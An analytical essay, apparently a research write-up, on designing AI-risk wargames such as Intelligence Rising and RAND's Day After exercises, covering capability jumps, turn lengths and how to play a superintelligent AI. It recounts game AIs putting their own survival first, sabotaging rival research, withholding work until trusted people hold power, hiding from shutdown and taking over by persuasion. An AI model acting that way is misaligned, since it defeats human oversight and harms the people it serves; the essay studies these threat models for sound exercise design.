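The study's AI cases also suggest caution. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current boom, was not a ten-year jump in accuracy, although the study's researchers had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison. Chess programs showed no such jump between 1984 and 2018.

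Whether a gain counts as a jump can depend on the assumed trend. The researchers found 17 moderate jumps across two measures of Royal Navy warship size when they assumed linear or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years when they assumed a hyperbolic curve. The growth law produces this kind of curve when r is 2. In a game that uses an explosive growth law, a gain is therefore a surprise only if it exceeds what that law would have produced.

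The choice of measure matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. Current AI models can also do well on one measure and fall short on another. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores. A card should therefore name what has improved. A jump in mathematics need not give a company better factory robots, and a facilitator who raises every ability at once is describing a much larger event.

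### Independent discoveries in Intelligence Rising

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes announce a breakthrough as an independent discovery, meaning no team researched it. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a breakthrough becomes public because either a team published it or the facilitator announced it as an independent discovery. Several companies then put much of their research effort into building radically transformative AI, the most advanced level in the game.

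Besides speeding up the game, the announcement can make a tie more likely. If a discovery opens the final step to everyone, a team that was behind can attempt it on the same turn as the leader. Some of the game's frequent ties may therefore have come from discoveries the facilitators introduced. A designer who wants to study whether one company can pull ahead should keep separate records of games with and without such announcements.

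A capability jump that only one team receives can make that team the leader by chance. If every team gains six months, the gaps between them stay the same, but a secret six-month gain for a company three months behind puts it three months ahead. The designer needs to choose who receives a jump as carefully as its size.

The game also uses shock events to represent outside start-ups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this as a limitation, since small companies have produced some of the most innovative AI, yet in the game they have no continuing role in the story. After a start-up appears and the world reacts, no one can bargain for it or refuse a merger. The facilitator could easily fix this by giving the start-up to a spare player for the rest of the game, who would also have a reason to resist when the big companies tried to buy the discovery.

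### Starting with the crisis at RAND

RAND, an American research organisation, runs "Day After" exercises that avoid the question of how to time a breakthrough. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some researchers define as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though the definition is disputed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), one of a series of reports with that title, gives the fullest account of the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours on a scenario RAND has written in advance. In many sessions they play senior officials advising the US president, while the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world much like today's apart from the changes it specifies.

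The exercise has only two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis involving AI, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second, the crisis usually gets worse, but sometimes it develops in an unexpected direction instead. The players then look back at their first response. In some sessions, they also work backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done before it began.

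*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, which uses this structure to present a possible capability jump. Players first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. On the second turn, a leading American company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

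The players therefore had to judge whether either claim was technically believable and how much time they had. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. If the facilitator had declared that AGI existed, the players would have skipped the dispute over evidence that real officials could hardly avoid.

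The format suits RAND's purpose, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to manage mainly through laws passed in advance, so policy will probably develop in response to crises. An exercise based on that view can start with the crisis, but it can't test the view because players never get a turn in which acting early might prevent the crisis. Working backwards at the end produces ideas for early action but doesn't show whether anyone would have taken it.

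### When a surprise seems arbitrary

Players sometimes complain that an announced jump is arbitrary, or that the designer added it to push them towards a conclusion. The first complaint is often mistaken, because real governments also face discoveries that they didn't cause and can't explain at first. A jump does become arbitrary when players have no way of finding out what happened, or when it cancels several turns of good decisions for the sake of drama.

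The complaint about steering is harder to dismiss. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators, who also helped design Intelligence Rising, steer its stories both explicitly and implicitly. They made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that participants would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had expected. Real progress was later closer to the game's pace than the designers had expected. This supports the pace they chose, but the players who changed their minds had seen only an assumption, without evidence for it.

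RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario shows how this can affect an exercise's findings. On the first turn, players learn that a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried it out. Smith and colleagues report that players in four runs considered it vital to identify attackers quickly. The scenario almost guaranteed that finding by withholding the attacker's identity. The conflict between the best responses was less predictable. Players wanted to confront China if it was responsible, but to work closely with it if an AI was.

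Several remedies are easy to implement. The facilitator can tell players before the game that outside jumps are possible and how likely they are, then seal the result of the draw in an envelope and open it at the end. The deck can also include disappointments, such as a promising training method that fails, so that surprises don't always make AI more powerful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention an option that needs more staff, a "white cell" of one or more people who only decide the outcomes of actions. Separating this job from the storytelling helps when players distrust the facilitator, but a white cell appointed by the designer may share the designer's assumptions.

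Running the same scenario with different groups makes steering easier to detect. RAND does this routinely. For example, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. But comparing groups that all get the same crisis only shows how different people react to it, and can't show what difference the crisis made.

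Hogan and Brennen compared conditions more directly in a simulated border crisis, with language models as the players. They ran it 20 times with each pairing of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run when both leaders were peace-minded, 4 when one was hawkish, and 14 when both were. They caution against relying on the exact frequencies, and language models may not react to a breakthrough as officials would. Still, a designer could use such a simulation to find a card that produces the same ending whatever the players do, and rewrite it before using it with people.

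Human players are much harder to assemble, so the designer should decide in advance which groups get a jump. If four groups each play six turns with a 10% chance of a jump per turn, exactly two groups will get one only 37% of the time. The designer should instead assign two groups to a version with the jump and two to a version without it, and tell all four that a jump is possible. If both pairs then recommend the same emergency powers, the jump probably wasn't what persuaded them.

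## Deciding how much time each turn covers

Whether players notice a capability jump depends partly on how much time a turn covers. Six months of extra progress is six turns' worth in a game with monthly turns, but a quarter of a turn's worth in a game with two-year turns. Designers have three main ways to set the length of a turn. Every turn can cover the same amount of calendar time, turns can get shorter on a schedule written before play, or each turn can last until AI capability has risen by a set amount.

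### Turn lengths in existing exercises

Most published exercises use turns of roughly equal length, but that length varies widely between exercises. CSER's page on the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* describes two-year rounds, so a session of about four hours covers ten to fourteen years. *AGI development role playing game* describes a student-run variant with five rounds of three years each.

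The AI Futures Project uses much shorter turns. It has published little about its rules, and one reader of its advertisement for a developer, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, complained of "precious little mechanical information". The turn lengths given here come from a player and a host. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls playing the AI in 30-minute rounds that each covered a few months, while AI improved at the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. In the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* hosted by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, each 30-minute turn covers one to three months, according to the event listing.

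| Exercise | Scenario time per turn | Playing time per turn | Playing time per scenario year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-run variant of Intelligence Rising | 3 years | 30–40 minutes | 10–13 minutes |
| Intelligence Rising | 2 years | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| AI Launch Game | 1 year, nominally | 2–4 minutes | 2–4 minutes |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | 1–3 months | about 30 minutes | 2–6 hours |
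| METR's rehearsal | half a working day | 15 minutes | about 125 hours |

The figures for the AI Launch Game assume ten turns in the 20 to 40 minutes that *Press Your Luck* gives for a whole game, and the figures for METR assume 250 working days a year. Excluding the AI Launch Game, scenario time per turn varies by a factor of about two thousand, but playing time per turn varies by a factor of less than three. Teams need roughly the same time to confer and write orders however much scenario time a turn covers.

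When a turn covers far more time than players have to play it, the mismatch can distort what an exercise appears to show. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that negotiations near the end of Intelligence Rising usually failed to satisfy both the US and China because the players were under time pressure. But if the final turn covered two years, that pressure came from the session's timetable, since real diplomats would have had time for dozens of meetings.

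### What fits into a turn of fixed length

Long turns of equal length suit slow institutions. In Intelligence Rising, a US election happens every two turns, and the facilitator resolves it with a die roll that accounts for unrest, the economy and foreign interference. The US team often spent its actions on trying to win the election. Long turns also suit chip factory construction. The facilitators had assumed that a planned factory in Arizona would start production in 2026 or 2027, and later noted that delays suggested a 2028 start. In their game, an error of that size shifts the factory by one turn at most.

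The drawback of two-year turns is that the facilitator must invent a decade or more of politics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made AI progress fast partly so that the geopolitical situation would still look familiar at the end of the game. The whole takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts about a year, so it could also fit within a single two-year turn.

With turns of one to three months, the exact length can determine whether the game reaches an election. The Montréal session opens in January 2028 and lasts three to four hours, which allows at most eight turns. With monthly turns, the game ends by August, before the presidential election. With three-month turns, the election falls in the fourth turn and the new president takes office in the fifth.

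Turn length also affects whether players discover that a response is too slow. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a wargame in which an AI openly went rogue and the players shut down servers around the world. The shutdown took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players lost. If a turn had covered six months and the facilitator had resolved the shutdown as a single action, it might have succeeded. With weekly turns, the AI player would have had a dozen or more moves during the shutdown.

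Only very short turns can show decisions people make overnight. In METR's rehearsal, the afternoon turn also covered the night, when AI agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work. Kwa found that researchers had to arrange their projects so that long, clearly defined tasks were ready by evening. A game with quarterly turns would leave out that choice and more alarming ones, such as whether a night-shift engineer should stop a training run without waiting for the chief executive.

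### Turns that shorten on a schedule

A designer who wants both treaties and overnight decisions can make each turn cover less time than the one before. For example, the first turn could cover a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Players then have time for legislation early on and make urgent decisions later. This schedule is easy to run because the facilitator can print the dates in advance.

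The weakness of this schedule is that it ignores what the players do. All the turns after the second add up to less than six months, however many there are. If the teams agree at the end of the second turn to pause AI research for a year, the pause outlasts the game, and they play the remaining, ever shorter turns without any improvement in AI. A schedule therefore works best for a scripted scenario in which players can't change the pace of research much.

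### One doubling per turn

The third clock ties the length of a turn to capability. If capability again follows dA/dt = 0.1A², starting from A = 1 with time in years, and each turn lasts until capability has doubled, then a turn that starts at capability A lasts 10/A − 10/(2A) = 5/A years. The table also shows what a company with a constant income of $20 billion a year would earn in each turn.

| Turn | Length | Years elapsed at the end | Capability at the end | Income during the turn |
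|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 5 | 2 | $100 billion |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 7.5 | 4 | $50 billion |
| 3 | 15 months | 8.75 | 8 | $25 billion |
| 4 | 7.5 months | 9.38 | 16 | $12.5 billion |
| 5 | 3.75 months | 9.69 | 32 | $6.3 billion |
| 6 | 8 weeks | 9.84 | 64 | $3.1 billion |
| 7 | 4 weeks | 9.92 | 128 | $1.6 billion |
| 8 | 2 weeks | 9.96 | 256 | $0.8 billion |

As in Solomonoff's model, the steps are equal but the takeoff is explosive, and all the turns together cover only 10 years. The facilitator calculates exactly how long each doubling takes, which avoids the delay caused by applying this equation once per fixed-length turn.

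Whether such a takeoff counts as fast depends partly on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines a slow takeoff as continuous, observable progress that "may still be superexponential", and a fast one as progress in jumps that outpace outside observers. Progress in the table is continuous, so the early turns fit the definition of slow. By turn 8, progress is still continuous, but capability doubles in two weeks and few outsiders could keep up.

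How quickly the turns shrink depends on the strength of the feedback. If each turn covers one doubling, it lasts 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, where r is the exponent in the growth law. Turns that halve in length each time imply an r of 2. If r is 1.2, each turn is only about 13% shorter than the last, and if r is 0.5, each is 41% longer. A designer who halves the length of every turn for dramatic effect is therefore assuming an extremely strong feedback loop. If each generation of research takes some minimum time, the turns should eventually stop shrinking.

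Players can change how long a turn lasts. If a treaty halves the pace of research at the start of turn 4, the next doubling takes 15 months instead of 7.5. A complete pause would make the turn endless, so the rules need to set a maximum length. Because the facilitator can calculate the length only after seeing everyone's orders, teams have to write orders without knowing how long they will apply. It helps to allow conditional orders, such as an instruction to inspect a laboratory as soon as its new model finishes training.

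### What goes wrong when turns shrink

Slow institutions stop affecting the game sooner than a designer might expect. In the example, a chip factory takes three years to build, so a team must order it by year 7, during the second turn, for it to open by the time capability becomes infinite. One ordered at the start of the third turn would open six months too late. If the game begins just after a US presidential election, only two more take place, in the first and third turns. From the fourth turn onwards, a law that takes nine months to pass can't pass in the turn it is proposed.

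Rules that give a fixed amount per turn also fail when turns cover different lengths of time. If a company received $100 billion every turn, its income would be $20 billion a year in turn 1 but about $2.6 trillion a year in turn 8. Designers need to scale income, building work and the chance of an accident to the length of the turn, along with the number of actions. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* allows each team two actions per round. If a designer kept that limit here, a government would take one action every two and a half years in turn 1 and one a week in turn 8, an unexplained increase in speed of about 128 times.

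Shortening the turns also gives players information that their characters may not have and that real organisations would not get. When the facilitator announces that the next turn covers only four weeks, every team learns that an intelligence explosion has begun, even if the leading company is working in secret and the other teams' spies have found nothing.

The facilitator can reduce this leak by shortening turns for ordinary crises too, such as a war scare or a disputed election, so that a four-week turn could have several causes. A fixed schedule leaks less if every group gets the same one, whether or not its game contains an explosion. Using short turns from the beginning removes the signal, but a ten-year scenario would need 120 monthly turns, or about 60 hours of play at half an hour each.

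### Separate clocks for research and politics

A better remedy for most of these problems is to let teams act at different speeds. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer reviews *The Endgame*, D. Scott Phoenix's three-round exercise for about 40 players, and objects that companies, governments, investors and the public all had to take the same kinds of action in the same amount of time. The review proposes giving each group different resources and powers, but the objection supports different speeds equally well. Forethought uses the term "asymmetric acceleration" for a world in which some things speed up much more than others.

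The facilitator can keep a calendar and give each order a completion date. The designer might allow a day for sanctions, two weeks for an inspection, nine months for a law, two years for a treaty and three years for a chip factory. At the end of every turn, the facilitator checks which orders are complete. In the doubling example, a government that starts work on a law at the beginning of turn 4, when capability is 8, gets it during turn 5, when capability is 20. Players then see for themselves that they wrote the law for a much weaker technology. The facilitator also uses the calendar to calculate income, multiplying the annual rate by the length of the turn.

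*Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* presents a tool called grim that has no regular turns. Players type actions into a program built on language models, and each action advances the game clock. This suits a small group that cooperates in a crisis. It is harder to use with rival teams, because a company's one-day decision and a government's one-year programme would have to advance the same clock.

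Rival teams can instead play short turns within longer ones. For instance, one political turn could cover three months and contain three monthly research turns. Companies would submit orders in each research turn, while governments could use only emergency powers until the political turn ended. As AI development speeds up, the facilitator can add research turns without making the legislature faster. The drawback is playing time. If each research turn takes ten minutes and the political round takes another twenty, three months of the scenario take 50 minutes to play.

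The calendar can also hold the parts of research that faster agents don't shorten, such as outside reviews and training runs.

### Starting close to superintelligence

The main alternative to shrinking turns is to skip the slow years. The Montréal session does this by starting with an AI that works like a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding. Covering a one-year takeoff in six to eight turns requires turns of about six to nine weeks, which is within the advertised range.

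Starting late makes even an explosive curve playable with turns of equal length. In the doubling example, suppose play begins when capability is already 16, seven and a half months before it becomes infinite. With monthly turns, capability rises to 18.5, 21.8, 26.7, 34.3, 48, 80 and then 240. It less than doubles in each of the first six turns, so players have several chances to respond before it triples in the seventh. At half an hour per turn, the seven turns take three and a half hours.

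But the designer now makes all the slow decisions. The opening scenario has to specify who owns the chip factories, whether an inspection treaty exists and how well the companies have protected their models. The players' options late in the game depend heavily on these choices.

*AGI animals wargame* illustrates the danger. It describes how 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds of a scenario adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise. The game opened in January 2029, and the facilitators announced artificial general intelligence after the second round. The US government banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, but one participant reflected that normal campaigning methods "didn't have time to play out". The designers had chosen a late start and only four rounds, which was bound to favour people who could act by decree. The participant's comment may still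 be a sound warning about a world in which AI arrives suddenly, but the game couldn't show whether a campaign that began five years earlier would have worked.

Running the same exercise from several starting points would help separate the two. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* lists the effort of varying the opening situation and takeoff speed among the limitations of manually run wargames. It takes less work to begin with two turns of two years each and then switch to monthly turns. With five monthly turns, the session still lasts three and a half hours, and the teams enter the takeoff with whatever factories and treaties they have arranged. The facilitator should announce the format beforehand but tie the switch to a capability level rather than a date, so that teams that slow AI down early get an extra two-year turn before the takeoff begins.

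## Keeping players in the game during an intelligence explosion

Short turns give people time to react, but an intelligence explosion eventually produces an AI that can outplan everyone in the room. If that AI is hostile and unrestrained, the human players can no longer change the outcome. The Superintelligence mod for Civilization V ends the game at that point, and everybody loses. Designers of tabletop exercises usually want play to continue, and each way of continuing assumes something different about the world.

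| Way of continuing play | What people still decide | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the pace of AI progress in advance | How to respond to it | Nobody can change the pace much |
| Give the AI its own player | Whether to trust it, bargain with it or fight it | The AI acts like an agent with goals, and a person can stand in for it |
| Separate the AI's ideas from its means | What access to people, machines and materials it gets | Physical work stays slow however clever the planner is |
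| Keep several AI systems in play | Which systems to back | No system gets far ahead of the rest |
| Allow pauses and treaties | Whether to agree, and whether to cheat | Rivals can check on each other, and there is time to negotiate |
| Put the explosion at the end and roll for the result | Everything that happens beforehand | People's choices stop mattering once the explosion is over |

### A fixed pace with an open response

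The AI Futures Project's exercise follows the pace of *AI 2027* and lets the players choose how their characters respond. The fixed pace makes the facilitator's job much easier, because they know before the session roughly what AI will be able to do in each round. The published scenario has two endings, and the organisers wanted to see which others the players could reach. Adler sat at a table of about a dozen people, including a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the whole AI safety community.

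Contrary Research also removed the dice from its scripted simulation. Five teams submit their decisions privately, and a language model acting as game master works out the combined result and narrates it. The designers promise that outcomes depend on strategy and negotiation, not luck. But outcomes also depend on the model's judgment of what is plausible, which players can't check against a rulebook.

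A schedule for AI progress stops working when players do something that would obviously disrupt it. In games of the AI Futures Project's exercise, players have agreed to stop AI development and missiles have destroyed data centres, so the facilitator must sometimes depart from the published pace. The facilitators' rules are not public, so outsiders can learn what happened in particular games, but not how much a given action delayed AI progress or whether another facilitator would have ruled the same way.

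A designer can avoid this uncertainty by treating the schedule as what happens if nobody interferes, and writing down how interference changes it. For example, if a strike destroys 60% of the leading company's computing power and research slows in proportion, a turn that would have added ten research-years adds four.

### An AI that can refuse

Adler, who played the AI, began by rolling dice for his character's values. He rolled an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. His character then became more capable every round, including at training even more powerful AI. Thomas Kwa, who ran METR's rehearsal, has played two games of the exercise in which the AI's goals were also drawn at random, from options that included good, bad and mixed goals.

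Drawing the AI's values at random prevents the human players from assuming that it is an enemy, but the draw can also decide the game. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, Mowshowitz describes an early version that he played in 2024. He represented OpenAI until a die roll settled a power struggle and he had to play Elon Musk instead. He attributes the game's good ending to the roll that gave the AIs values close to true morality. The players had arranged a pause near the end, but he thought it was too loose to work and that badly motivated AIs would have prevented a stricter one.

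When a player controls the AI, the AI can refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement. In one exercise, the AIs all had bad values but refused to build superintelligences because they doubted they could control them. In a game based on *AI 2027*, the American AI stopped contributing to research until people it trusted were in power at the company, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

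These refusals make sense, because an AI with its own goals has the same problem controlling its successor that people have controlling it. But it also faces the same race that people do, since a competitor's AI may go ahead if it refuses. An AI slightly cleverer than people might also work out how to control its successor. A designer shouldn't treat refusal as either impossible or certain.

Being able to refuse to help gives the AI player a lot of bargaining power. If a company's research speed is its base pace times its AI's multiplier, a company with a multiplier of 25 loses 96% of its speed when its AI stops helping. The rules should specify whether the company can retrain the AI, how long that takes and whether it can fall back on an older model. Otherwise the facilitator will have to decide in the middle of an important negotiation.

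The AI player also needs something to do before the AI is powerful. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests that the AI's players begin as little more than spectators and gain abilities as companies release better models. The same review reports that playtesters of *The Endgame* couldn't tell whether the three-person team playing "The AI" was a superintelligence with its own aims or a group of people misusing powerful models. The opening instructions should specify which one the team represents.

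### Planning on behalf of a superintelligence

Adler concedes that all his plans were probably worse than what a real superintelligence could devise. This is the central difficulty with having a person play the AI. A few rules can simulate an AI's greater speed or its many copies, but they can't help players come up with plans they are unable to think of.

One solution is for the AI player to state an aim and let the facilitator decide whether the AI achieves it. The player might say that the AI is trying to win over a company's board, without explaining how. The facilitator estimates the odds that the best human team would succeed, then raises them according to the AI's level. The table shows a rule that triples the odds at each level.

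| AI's level above the best human team | A hard task | A nearly impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 87% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 95% | 7.5% |

Multiplying a superintelligence's odds of success preserves the difference between hard tasks and hopeless ones, which is lost if the facilitator simply rules that it succeeds. But the factor of three is an assumption about how much intelligence can achieve, which people disagree about more than almost anything else in the game.

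The timing of superhuman AI persuasion had a large effect on the result of Mowshowitz's game. He argues that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then add unlimited time to think, close attention to every signal and rehearsals against simulated listeners. He was replying to people who accept that AI will become very capable but think those persuaders are already near the limit. His argument is a strong reason to expect some improvement over the best humans, but how much is unclear, because listeners can also become suspicious or stop listening. Kwa also came away unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. A designer should therefore set the odds for persuasion separately, before play.

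This method also makes the facilitator a bottleneck. One commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* had played *The Endgame* (an hour and a half) and the AI Futures Project's exercise (more than six hours), and wished that rulings on creative strategies in both had depended less on quick judgements by an overworked game master. A printed table of odds makes rulings faster and more consistent, but not more likely to be accurate.

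### More minds for the AI

Another solution is to make the AI's side smarter. *Two AI risk related game design ideas* includes a role-playing game in which the players are the AI and can pause the action to talk for as long as they like, which represents fast thinking. The AI copies in *AI 2027* run at 50 times human speed, so one player would need 25 hours to match a copy's thinking in a half-hour turn. Fifty people conferring for half an hour would also supply 25 hours, but they would spend much of that time explaining ideas to each other. Another commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes having an online audience play the AI together.

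The same role-playing game represents better judgement by giving the AI "undo" tokens. If a plan fails, the players spend a token to take it back, on the theory that a wiser AI would have foreseen the failure. An AI with three tokens gets four attempts, so a plan with a 30% chance of success on each attempt works 76% of the time. A plan with a 1% chance still works only 4% of the time. The tokens make the AI much better at choosing among its players' ideas but don't give it new ones.

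In an exercise with rival teams, undoing an action is awkward because the other teams have already seen it. The facilitator can get nearly the same effect by letting the AI player secretly submit several plans, rolling for each, and revealing only the one the player chooses.

In *The Treacherous Turn* (2023), the players jointly act as a misaligned AI in the modern world, and the game master controls the humans who oppose them, according to *The Treacherous Turn is finished*. An intelligence explosion can't push these players out of the game, because it happens to their own character. The format is useful for finding weaknesses in safety plans, but it can't show how rival governments would bargain with each other, because the game master plays them all.

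AI systems can also help to play the AI. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés took part in a wargame about an Arctic crisis with an AI-powered adversary. National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes the game as a test of whether such a system could credibly simulate a state. In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, language models play the companies that built them (Claude acts for Anthropic and Gemini for Google DeepMind), and a jury updates the world each turn. Both projects aim for believable behaviour, but an AI could imitate a state perfectly without planning better than its opponents, which a superintelligence would have to do.

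Giving an AI assistant to only one side can still create a useful gap in ability. The facilitator might give the AI player the strongest model available and the human teams an older model or none. The gap will be uneven, because current models are much better at some kinds of planning than others, but it doesn't depend on the facilitator declaring the AI cleverer.

### A fixed list of powers

A designer can also write down what the AI can do at each tier of capability. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests that a weak AI might cause cyberattacks or persuade people to act, while a stronger one might control money, computing power or military units. At around the sixth tier, the AI would be almost unstoppable unless the whole world put everything else aside to fight it. Its current tier would probably be secret, so that the danger could grow without the other players noticing.

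With a list like this, the AI player doesn't need to be brilliant. The rules specify what each power does, so the player only has to decide when to use it. This works well for newcomers and for large public games with little time for rulings. But the AI can never do anything the designer didn't think of, which removes the kind of surprise that makes superintelligence worrying.

A policy exercise probably works best when the AI player states aims and the facilitator uses fixed odds to decide whether they succeed, because the human teams then have to respond to what the AI achieves and nobody has to invent its methods. Having a team play the AI makes more sense when the purpose is to discover strategies.

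### What the AI can think of and what it can do

Even an AI with excellent plans needs computers, equipment and people to carry them out. *Two AI risk related game design ideas* illustrates this with a modification of the strategy game StarCraft in which players can build a supercomputer that summons a stronger human player. The newcomer starts with only the supercomputer and is eliminated if they lose it. The summoner can give them some units in the hope of help, but only the newcomer knows whose side they are on. A newcomer rated 400 Elo points higher would beat the summoner ten times out of eleven from an equal start, but here they depend on the summoner to give them units.

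Policy exercises have no skill rankings, but they can use the same separation. Suppose an AI takes on a project that would take people nine months to design and six months to build. If it thinks 50 times as fast as they do, the design takes less than six days, but the building still takes six months, or two quarterly turns. If it also doubles the speed of building, the other players have one turn to respond instead of two. The exercise designer therefore needs to set two numbers, one for how much AI speeds up thinking and another for how much it speeds up physical work.

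Physical limits matter less when the AI can get people to act for it. Kwa reports that AIs could effectively take over by persuasion early in a game, when they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. Beyond a certain level of capability, every important character needed AI advisers to keep up. Mowshowitz noticed something similar in his game, where the characters handed decisions to the AIs because anyone who didn't would lose to someone who did.

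Players can remain busy while making fewer and fewer real decisions. A designer can turn this into a choice by letting teams ask the AI player for advice. For instance, an ordinary action might succeed on a roll of 5 or 6, while one that follows the AI's advice succeeds on a 3 or higher. The advice doubles the chance of success from 33% to 67%, and the team has to decide whether that is worth giving the AI more influence.

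### Several AI systems

If several AIs have similar abilities, one explosion need not decide everything. The number of AIs a game should have depends on what counts as a separate AI. In the second of Kwa's games, copies of the same AI often came into conflict when they had different instructions. In principle, the world contained thousands or millions of AI factions, but the top five held roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. OpenAI's copies, which had essentially the same instructions, made up about 20% of all AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. A game can therefore represent most of the power with a handful of AI factions, as long as computing power stays this concentrated.

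It is harder to say whether weaker AIs can restrain a hostile one. In one wargame from *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, players shut down servers around the world and also switched off every AI that might have competed with the one in hiding. They then settled the result by discussion rather than by a rule or die roll, and largely agreed that the surviving AI would probably outmanoeuvre everybody.

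The account contrasts this with Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. If AIs that share human values can use the same strategies as hostile ones, the contest should depend mainly on which side has more resources. Suppose a rogue AI runs on 0.1% of the world's computing power and each side's influence is proportional to its share. The rogue is almost irrelevant until the shutdown, which leaves it as the only AI still running. On this assumption, the players made their position much worse by switching everything off.

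But the strategy-stealing assumption also requires people to let their own AIs fight at full speed with little supervision, which is a large risk if those AIs are untrustworthy too. A group that believes one hidden superintelligence always wins will reach a different verdict from one that believes in strategy stealing, even if both played the same game. The facilitator should ask the players which view they hold before play begins, or at least before they vote on the ending.

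### Pauses and treaties

Kwa's two games differed mainly in which government wanted to stop AI development. In the first, the US president was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the organisers expect in reality. The president led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the worried and competent government was China's, which considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

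Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. In the first game, the US was winning the race and could return to it if talks failed, so China was ready to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the US by supporting it. In the second game, China asked for a deal, but it had less computing power and influence than the US, and nothing to offer a leading country that didn't fear AI. This explanation is plausible, but two games can't establish it, since the players and the AI's randomly drawn goals may also have affected the outcomes.

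The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little chance to build support. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed for a deal earlier. A designer could test his suggestion by starting the same scenario a year or two earlier.

The first game resembles AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and lists tabletop exercises among its influences. A game that begins with an unusually capable and worried president can explore how such a deal would work, but it provides little evidence that a president would propose one.

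A successful pause creates the opposite problem for the facilitator, who now has years to fill. An eleven-year pause would take 44 quarterly turns, so turns have to become longer while the pause holds. The facilitator can roll once per scenario year to see whether the agreement survives. If it has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it lasts all eleven years 72% of the time. With a 10% chance each year, it lasts 31% of the time.

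Players can also break a treaty deliberately. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator can secretly ask each party whether it will comply, and cheating is harder if the players have put more effort into verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheats. This can happen even if each team is unlikely to cheat. If four teams each independently have a 20% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat 59% of the time.

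### Intelligence Rising's final roll

Intelligence Rising puts its most advanced AI at the end of the game. The technology tree has four levels, and basic research at the fourth leads to two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is artificial general intelligence, which in the game means a system that pursues goals on its own. The other is a broad collection of AI services that together have comparable effects. Players don't have to act after the transformation, because the facilitator narrates what happens next.

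Several teams often reach this point on the final turn, and each rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly. Players usually still have to roll even when everyone has obeyed a treaty, because they may not have solved the technical problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say everybody should find it unacceptable for humanity's survival to depend on dice. As a game rule, though, the roll is an honest way to represent the designers' uncertainty, provided that players can improve the odds. Facilitators varied somewhat in how they decided whether a system was safe, so the same preparations may not have led to the same odds in every game.

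Rolling separately for each system's safety makes a good ending less likely when teams tie. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% when one team succeeds but only 41% when four do, because all four systems must be safe. This assumes that the systems fail independently. If all four companies rely on the same safety methods, their systems may well be safe or fail together, and a single shared roll would be more accurate.

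No team in the 43 games chose to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all of them and many of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Companies tended to neglect safety until the end, then rush to research the safety technologies they were missing.

The timing makes this result hard to interpret. Suppose two teams can each deploy a system with a 60% chance of being safe, and another turn of safety work would raise that to 80%. The chance of a good ending is 36% if both deploy now, 48% if only one waits, and 64% if both wait. A team that cared only about avoiding disaster would wait whatever its rival did. But on the last turn, a team that waits can't deploy later, so it gives up its chance of winning.

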